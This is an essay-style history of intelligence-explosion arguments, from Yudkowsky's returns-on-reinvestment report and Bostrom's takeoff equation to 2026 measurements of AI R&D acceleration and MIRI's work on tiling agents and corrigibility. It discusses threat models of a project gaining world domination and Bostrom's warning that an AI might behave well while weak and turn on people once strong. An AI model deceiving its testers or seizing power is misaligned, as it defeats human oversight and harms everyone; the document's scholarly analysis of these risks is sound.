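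Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart extended Moore's law at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that better chips might become harder to design at the same rate as their designers became more intelligent. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through the thinking time between Socrates and Turing in about 21 hours, and he could not believe they would still need eighteen months to design the next chip.

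He also objected that people who take the outside view disagree about which past cases to use. Kurzweil used Moore's law and Hanson used the arrival of farming and industry, while someone in an online discussion compared the singularity to other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. People who choose different comparisons have little left to discuss, whereas causal models at least let them argue about whether a proposed cause is real.

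The Lucas critique gives a good reason to expect old trends to break, but it does not show what the new trend will be. Nobody can directly observe how hard the next improvement will be, and Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Under the heading "Three Steps Toward Formality", he proposed that researchers narrow the choice of models by writing down possible curves for the returns on each kind of investment, stating exactly how each curve relates to the historical record, and discarding those that the record contradicts. Each side could then specify which curves it thought history had ruled out. He did not carry out this programme himself, but hoped that economists would.

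### Publication and follow-up

MIRI announced the 93-page report in *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* and invited technical readers to apply to join a private mailing list. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky described the report as a compact successor to his debate with Hanson. A commenter there thought a competent technical writer could turn it into a paper in a few days or a week and make it suitable for submission, though much of it would have to be cut. It remained a technical report that no journal had reviewed.

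*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, by Katja Grace, was the institute's main follow-up and appeared the same year. Grace collected records of improvement in programs for logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, simulating physics, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. For example, if faster machines added 100 rating points to chess programs over some period, better algorithms would typically add another 50 to 100. Progress was mostly incremental, and fairly smooth over periods of several years.

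Grace's figures were less favourable to software than Yudkowsky's report, which had claimed that in most improving fields a new algorithm on a ten-year-old computer beats an old algorithm on a new one. The smooth progress in her figures also gives little support to his expectation of sudden jumps from insight. But Grace measured how fast human researchers had made progress without accounting for how many there were or how hard they worked, which an estimate of returns requires.

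Bostrom's 2014 book expressed the relationship in an equation but didn't fit it to data. Economists took up the question mostly by extending their own theories of growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could become explosive if machines automated the production of ideas, but that essential tasks that are hard to improve could prevent this.

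### From *k* to *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed Yudkowsky's question more directly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research but had no new chips. The answer depends mainly on a parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

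Suppose software has just doubled in efficiency, so the same chips can do twice as much research a day. The next doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one did, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how quickly small differences in *r* add up.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling (first = 1) | Time for all ten doublings |
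|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3.3 |

Both *r* and *k* have a threshold of 1, but the chain of improvements dies out if *k* stays below 1, whereas software keeps improving without limit if *r* is below 1, though more and more slowly. An *r* of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, as does a constant *k* above 1. If *r* is higher, the growth rate itself rises until growth meets some physical limit.

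Estimates of *r* from the past work of human programmers include about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson concluded that returns could well be high enough for an explosion. In a later 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

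These models assume that more thinking can largely make up for a fixed supply of computing power, which AI researchers need for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with data from four AI companies. They found that labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. The estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and the available data are not enough to tell whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process anyway.

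### What companies measured in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to look for the effect directly. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November, after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

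METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and few contributions were fully autonomous. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The result was still larger than many informed people had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalled that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

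METR acknowledged two weaknesses in the comparison. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. There is some evidence against the second concern, because Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures of AI ability had already sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024. That finding also shows that progress can accelerate because people invent a new kind of model, without AI improving itself.

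Figures on how much work AI does are less informative still. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this meant each researcher's output had more than doubled, if the code was of the same quality, but some colleagues disagreed. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent for launching them. Agents still rarely did high-level planning, and the tasks that resist automation could come to limit the pace of research, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted. Muehlhauser and Salamon had described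 this bottleneck with their example of 100 tasks.

On many benchmarks, agents can now make progress on narrow research tasks whose results are easy to check. They did much worse when they also had to judge which ideas to pursue. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for using AI models unspent.

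Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment that thezvi quoted, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and METR's report, the company seemed to have crossed it already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Because Cotra relied on METR's report, her view adds no separate evidence about returns.

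Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress in each period, and every unit leads to *k* more. The measurements show that improvements in AI now help to produce further improvements, so *k* is above zero, but they do not show that it is above 1. With *k* below 1, the pace settles at 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.5 is enough to double it. The neutron level in Fermi's experiment likewise rose and levelled off each time his team pulled the control rod out another step, until the last step made the reaction self-sustaining. A doubling does not rule out a *k* above 1, because a process with *k* above 1 would also double its pace as it grew. The agents' failures at open-ended research do not rule it out either, because many small improvements could sustain growth without any of them matching the best human work.

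To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much each new model speeds up work on the next, over several generations, after accounting for changes in staff and computing power. METR (2026) noted in July that such evidence always arrives late, since progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities. In November it found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders cannot attempt the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In the statement that ETV Bharat quoted, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster.

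## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and its academic reviewers

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), published by Oxford University Press, brought many of the ideas in Yudkowsky's 2013 report to a much larger audience. Bostrom asked how machines might surpass human intelligence, how quickly they would then move far beyond it, and whether people could still control them. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, newspaper columnists tried to refute them, and academics reviewed it in journals.

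In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations", and wrote that the case for taking superintelligence seriously need not depend on extrapolating growth curves. He also wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

### What the book owes to the institute

Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon for discussions, and Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments. Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, who also worked for the institute, helped to prepare the manuscript. The bibliography lists nine works by Yudkowsky, seven of them published by the institute or posted online. Bostrom cited one of them, a blog post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, for an example much like his own simplest model of takeoff. He also gave a section to coherent extrapolated volition,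 the 2004 proposal that Muehlhauser had wanted to see in academic language.

Ben Goertzel, who had proposed the "AI Nanny" in the 2012 symposium, reviewed the book in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2015. He concluded that nearly all its core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time, often in a blunter and more extreme form. But influence ran in both directions, as Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998, two years before the institute existed. Bostrom's main contributions on takeoff were clear definitions and an equation simple enough for critics to work with.

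### The takeoff equation

In Bostrom's definition, a takeoff begins when a machine matches a typical adult of 2014 who has the usual information sources and technology. It ends when the machine is far more capable than all of humanity combined. In between, the speed of improvement depends on two things:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *R* is its recalcitrance, or how strongly it resists improvement. High recalcitrance corresponds to what Yudkowsky called low returns on cognitive reinvestment. *O* is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. This effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the system starts to contribute more than everyone else.

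In the simplest case, recalcitrance stays at a constant *k* and only the system works on improving itself, using all its intelligence, so *O* = *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which is the equation for continuously compounded interest. The solution is *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level, so intelligence doubles every 0.69*k* units of time.

If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*². Dividing by *I*² and integrating gives 1/*I*₀ − 1/*I* = *t*, where *I*₀ is the starting level, so *I* = 1/(1/*I*₀ − *t*). Intelligence becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*I*₀. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion.

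Bostrom's own example combines outside help with falling recalcitrance. Before the crossover, researchers supply a constant effort *c* and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law plus better software. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. The doubling time fixes *c* at ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month. At the crossover the system's contribution equals that of the researchers, so *I* = *c*, and from then on

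d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

With *t* in months after the crossover, the solution is *I* = *c*e^(*ct*)/(2 − e^(*ct*)). The denominator reaches zero at exactly 18 months, when e^(*ct*) = 2. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover less than a day before the 18-month limit.

The table compares this example with two alternatives. All three systems start from the crossover at the same speed and put all their intelligence into improving themselves. They differ only in what happens to recalcitrance afterwards.

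| Intelligence (crossover = 1) | Recalcitrance keeps falling, as in the example | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 100 | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 | 17.97 months | 13.5 years | About 2,150 years |

Every column includes the feedback loop, so the explosion within 18 months comes mostly from the assumption about recalcitrance. Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration and said that recalcitrance would stop falling near physical limits, if not sooner. He also conceded in an endnote that chips had improved more slowly than Moore's law suggests, after allowing for the growing investment in them, but he thought that counting software progress as well made the 18-month figure more plausible.

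The blogger Ben Hoffman examined this assumption in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. He cited a study of many industries in which costs had fallen exponentially. Production typically doubled faster than costs halved, so much of the progress could have come from doing more work, without each unit of work becoming more productive. Thorstad (2024) later used the example's growth rates in his case against Bostrom in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

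The example avoids one difficulty with Chalmers's argument, where a change of scale could turn exponential growth into much slower growth. If intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months on one scale, it also does so on any other scale that has no upper limit. But the choice of scale still affects whether it is reasonable to think recalcitrance falls, and Bostrom gave no units for it. He said the equation would remain "merely qualitative" until someone specified how to measure its terms.

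### Why he expected a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how much time they would leave people to respond. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, long enough to negotiate treaties and train new experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, so governments would have to rely mostly on existing institutions. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so its outcome would depend on preparations made beforehand. He acknowledged that changes this large and quick had no precedent "outside myth and religion", yet he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

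Some of Bostrom's reasons concerned algorithms. If programmers lacked a single key insight, finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it. Progress could also be hidden, and he imagined an AI with a specialised problem-solver and a weaker general reasoner. The general reasoner might improve quickly for a long time without affecting the system's results, because the problem-solver still gave better answers. Once the general reasoner overtook it, the whole system would suddenly start improving at the faster rate.

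Bostrom also borrowed an argument from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. A village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people think of them as far apart. An AI that improved steadily along that scale might therefore seem stupid for years and then pass the whole human range in a month or so.

Even if better algorithms were hard to find, the first human-level system might have two other resources available. One was the knowledge that people had already written down, which Bostrom called a content overhang. He imagined a successor to TextRunner, a program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. If the successor could read as well as a ten-year-old, it could master the Library of Congress within weeks. The other resource was hardware. If the system ran on one personal computer, a million dollars could buy thousands of times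 as much computing power, but a system that already needed a supercomputer would be much harder to expand.

Effort would also increase, because a promising project would attract money and researchers, and after the crossover the AI would supply most of the effort. Bostrom therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff was possible even if recalcitrance rose slightly.

A participant in the LessWrong reading group discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* found the chapter's case for speed weak, arguing that the overhangs had probably been used up already and that each could give only one boost. This objection has held up well for the content overhang. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models approached human ability, so there was no large store of unread text left for them to absorb at the human level. The leading models also require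 large and expensive data centres, which are closer to Bostrom's supercomputer than to his personal computer. His argument about effort has held up better, because investment surged once the approach looked promising.

### From a lead to world domination

The speed of takeoff mattered to Bostrom because it could affect whether the leading project gained a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as enough technological and other superiority "to achieve complete world domination". A project with this advantage might form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

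To estimate how large leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and crewed spaceflight. The slower country was between 1 and 60 months behind. A takeoff lasting days would therefore almost certainly end before a second project began its own takeoff, while one lasting decades would include many projects.

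In moderate takeoffs, the outcome depends on when growth speeds up. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and a rival is six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival still needs three months to reach the crossover. The leader could then shut the rival down, even though their takeoffs overlapped.

Hanson had argued in 2008 that information leaks would keep rivals close together. Bostrom accepted that imitation helps followers but thought it might stop working if the gap grew too wide, as a cyclist who falls far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. Once the AI ran the project instead of its human staff, there would also be no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. But an endnote mentions that someone could steal the AI on a portable memory device.

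Hoffman added an economic condition, that a self-improving AI pulls away from everyone else only if it improves faster by working on itself than by trading. In his model, an AI can earn money to buy hardware or spend its time improving its own software. If the two matter equally, it does best by dividing its effort equally between them, whatever the price of hardware. Its progress would then remain partly tied to the wider economy, but it could still get far ahead if it kept its software improvements secret.

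The part of Bostrom's argument about what happens after the crossover remains untested, because no AI has passed that point. People still run today's leading companies, so the close race among them does not settle the matter.

### What AI researchers expected

To find out what experts thought, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller also sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, telling them that the results would appear in Bostrom's book. They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and then about machines that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the full results. The table shows the median answers. The answers in the last two columns assume that human-level machines already exist.

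| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
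| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Across all groups, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The combined figures depend heavily on who replied. About two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and enthusiasts for general AI were the largest group. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence within 30 years only an even chance. The dates also exclude "never" answers, which made up 4 per cent of responses to the question about an even chance and 16.5 per cent of responses to the one about a 90 per cent chance.

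Compared with the survey's respondents, Bostrom thought human-level AI could well take longer to arrive, but that superintelligence would probably follow it sooner. Respondents thought a rapid takeoff was possible but unlikely, so the survey supported his claim that the subject deserved attention, though not his view of takeoff.

Müller and Bostrom had also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, and let people choose as many as they liked. The most common choice was cognitive science, which 48 per cent selected. Between 35 and 40 per cent selected each of artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's leading systems.

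Later surveys questioned far more people. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers. On the question most like Müller and Bostrom's, the median date for an even chance was 2057. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers had a response rate of about 15 per cent. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This was a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most professions.

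More than 1,000 researchers answered the next large survey, in December 2024. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them.

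Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters had correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

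Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions for the year with the results. Forecasters expected a top score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 40.7. Their predictions were fairly close on programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

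These comparisons concern how soon machines will reach a given level. They offer little evidence about how long machines will take to go from human level to superintelligence, which is what Bostrom and the respondents disagreed about.

### Whether recalcitrance would rise

The most direct reply to the equation came from Sebastian Benthall of the University of California, Berkeley. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, let both optimisation power and recalcitrance increase in a straight line with intelligence:

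d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*)/(*cI* + *d*)

As *I* becomes large, *b* and *d* hardly matter, and the speed approaches the constant *a*/*c*. Intelligence then grows linearly, without an explosion. Benthall thought this plausible because a system would make the easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for each one.

Benthall went on to ask what self-improvement could achieve in prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule, which combines a prior, meaning its initial beliefs about which hypotheses are likely, with data. He identified four ways to do this better:

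- Accuracy: a system can apply the rule more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- Speed: it can find faster algorithms, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- The prior: it has no intelligent way to improve this without data, because the prior is by definition what it believes before seeing any.
- Data: better data can always help, but the system has to get it from the outside world.

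He concluded that a machine could not undergo an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code, and that policy should focus on access to data. He did not consider the argument decisive.

Benthall wrongly claimed that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. Bostrom had described how progress slows after the easiest improvements, and his argument for a fast or moderate takeoff allowed for a slight rise in recalcitrance. The existence of limits on prediction also does not establish how far away they are. Exact Bayesian reasoning about a complicated world needs so much computation that real systems remain far below the ideal. Bostrom expected much of the early growth to come from hardware and existing data, and Benthall agreed that these could improve a system.

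Benthall's equation shows that feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion, but growth can be dangerous without accelerating. A system that doubled its intelligence on the first day and then gained the same amount every day would be a thousand times as intelligent in under three years, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single number that could increase without limit. Davis thought the case for a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence became much weaker without this simplification. Researchers know how to measure speed and memory, but not how these relate to intelligence in general.

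Davis accepted that Einstein and the village idiot are close in intelligence compared with a mouse. But he denied that this meant AI would progress quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, since scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities all people share. He also argued that running a machine ten times as fast only saves time, because the slower machine could do the same work given ten times as long.

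His point about speed is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. In a race, a project that does ten years of research in one year has an enormous advantage over its rivals. The evidence since 2015 is mixed on how quickly AI can go from ordinary to exceptional ability. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 94 per cent in September 2026, so in mathematics AI crossed much of that range in about two years. This was faster than Davis's argument suggests but far slower than the month in Yudkowsky's illustration. It also happened in a field where computers can check the answers, and large teams of people did much of the work.

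Vincent Müller, Bostrom's partner in the survey, and Michael Cannon later objected in the journal *Ratio* that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. An explosion to superintelligence requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals, so a machine that had it might reconsider a foolish goal. But Bostrom's claim that a machine could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

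The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a machine could examine its goal and still keep it, and that enough instrumental intelligence would be dangerous on its own. His reply is stronger when applied to takeoff, because a machine needs to be good at AI research to improve itself, and it can do that research in pursuit of almost any goal. Müller and Cannon's argument therefore bears more on what goals a superintelligence would have than on how quickly it could arrive.

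### What could count as evidence

Bostrom wrote early in his chapter on takeoff that any takeoff "will likely be explosive". By the end, he acknowledged that nobody knew well how recalcitrance behaved near the human level. Goertzel's review criticised this kind of move, from arguing that something terrible could happen to treating it as likely. He also thought that Bostrom's worries applied mainly to machines built to maximise a fixed reward. In Goertzel's view, an intelligent system develops together with its surroundings, and its goals develop too. This view gives a reason to doubt some of the worst scenarios, but people can still build reward-maximising systems, and developers have since widely used training by reward.

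In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher raised a related problem with Bostrom's warning that an unfriendly AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. Danaher compared this warning with sceptical theism, the view that people cannot judge whether God has good reasons for allowing evil, because those reasons may lie beyond human understanding. In both cases, what people observe cannot count against the belief. Danaher argued that if good behaviour is never evidence of safety, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from testing AI.

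The seriousness of this problem depends partly on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study many systems that can deceive people but not yet overpower them, while a fast one might leave no time for a second test. Bostrom's more recent work leaves more room for human choice during the transition. In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he argued that under many assumptions, people alive today would do best if developers moved quickly to advanced AI and then paused briefly before deploying it fully. Such a pause requires people to interrupt the takeoff, which would be nearly impossible if it lasted only hours or days.

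## The institute's turn from takeoff to mathematics

While Bostrom was still writing *Superintelligence*, the Singularity Institute decided to leave most of the work on takeoff to him and others. In early 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and began to spend most of its research budget on mathematics.

### A new name and a new programme

Singularity University, a Californian company that runs courses on new technology, bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012. The institute agreed to rename itself so that people would not confuse it with the company. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had also warned against a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the rationality training, and MIRI kept only the research.

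That April, MIRI (2013) gave its reasons for the new programme in a post on strategy. It planned less outreach because FHI and a new centre at Cambridge were doing more and had prestige that MIRI could not match. It preferred mathematics to forecasting partly because few people could forecast AI well, and most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. The other main reason was academic "traction". A paper about AI risk depends on several disputed assumptions, whereas a mathematician can enjoy a precisely stated problem without accepting any of them. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

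Muehlhauser gave another reason for the shift in *2013 in Review* (2014), MIRI's report on its year. He wrote that it was very hard to find evidence about takeoff speed without extensive research. He thought it might take ten doctoral theses to justify a 2:1 update on a question like this, which would move someone from an even chance of a fast takeoff to two chances in three. MIRI still did some work on the subject. Its staff spent over 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book, and Yudkowsky's microeconomics report came out in 2013.

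These were good reasons to expect that MIRI could produce mathematics and that academics would notice it, but much weaker reasons to think the mathematics would make AI safer. In 2013 MIRI held five workshops for 35 researchers, three of whom were assistant professors or more senior. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could spend all day on closely related questions of no use to the institute. The most useful contributions came from people who were thinking about Friendly AI, so MIRI could not simply hand the problems to mathematicians who did not share its concerns. The leading researchers Muehlhauser approached often complained that the work was not formal or clear enough.

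### Trusting a successor

One of the main problems came from the takeoff scenario, in which an AI rewrites itself many times and might accidentally change its goals each time. If this happened in one rewrite out of a thousand, the original goals would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a rare error. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an AI could instead prove that its successor was safe. They called such AIs "tiling agents" because each one builds a similar or better version of itself in a repeating pattern, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

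An operating system might be able to rewrite its own code but be forbidden to overwrite a certain file. The current version, A, acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe for the file. Before installing a more intelligent version, B, that follows the same rule, A cannot check all of B's future actions, because B is meant to come up with actions that A would not. A therefore needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe really is safe.

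A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents T from giving this guarantee. It applies to any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no such system can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P.
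3. This is equivalent to saying that the enlarged system contains no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, it must therefore be inconsistent. If assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

A can therefore trust B's proofs only about actions that A itself has already proved safe. If T could prove the general guarantee, it could also prove every statement, including that overwriting the file is safe.

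One way round this is to let a stronger system check a weaker one. A uses T₃, which can prove that T₂ is reliable, B uses T₂, and B's successor uses T₁. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the basic parts of a tower of such systems in a theorem-proving program. The tower can have any number of levels, given a strong enough assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. But each machine has a weaker logic than the one that designed it, and the last cannot approve any successor. Chalmers's example of 49 generations would need about 49 levels.

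One of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested in 2016 that a large finite number of levels would be enough. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that this helped "in a sense". He said that MIRI did not expect anyone to run such agents, but was interested in why the best existing models of reasoning failed when a system reasoned about itself.

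The obstacle also depends on agents requiring proof. People trust their future selves without proof, though they do not rewrite their own brains thousands of times. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which some of these agents would preserve their properties.

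### The 2014 agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein called this problem "Vingean reflection", after Vinge's point that nobody can predict exactly what a mind more intelligent than their own will do. Their agenda also covered how to make an AI's mistakes correctable and how to specify what it should value. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, including one on "corrigibility", meaning that an AI does not resist its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off.

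The agenda appeared in 2017 as a chapter in *The Technological Singularity*, another Springer collection. MIRI's staff had argued in Springer's 2012 volume that an intelligence explosion was likely, but in the new chapter they mostly discussed the technical work that such an event would require. Some of the related papers appeared at workshops of the AAAI, the association whose panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, so these papers showed that MIRI was in contact with the field more than that the field approved of its work. Others appeared at refereed conferences on theorem proving and on uncertainty in AI.

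### The 2016 reviews

The best evidence of what specialists thought of MIRI's work comes from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who had written a critical review of the institute four years earlier, was now Open Philanthropy's executive director. The organization asked eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, and four technical advisers to assess MIRI's recent work. The advisers included Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Another staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

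Besides Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, most of the work concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a calculation would settle. A sensible person would assign a probability of about 1/10 to the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π being 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. A system that reasons about long computations, including its own, needs a way to handle such cases.

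The table summarises the reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Paper | Outside reviewers' opinion | Work needed to match it | Advisers' rating as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | An important milestone, exceptionally well written | Under a year, for one of about 20 qualified people | "Fairly typical" from one, "less promising than usual" from another |
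| *Inductive Coherence* | Of limited interest | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Adds little, and the proofs have gaps | Weeks for an expert, according to one; a day or two for a good graduate student, according to the other | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

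One professor wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". An adviser objected that the guarantees in *Inductive Coherence* described only what a method would do eventually. With limited computing time, which is all an AI in use ever has, the same method could assign certainty to something it had not proved.

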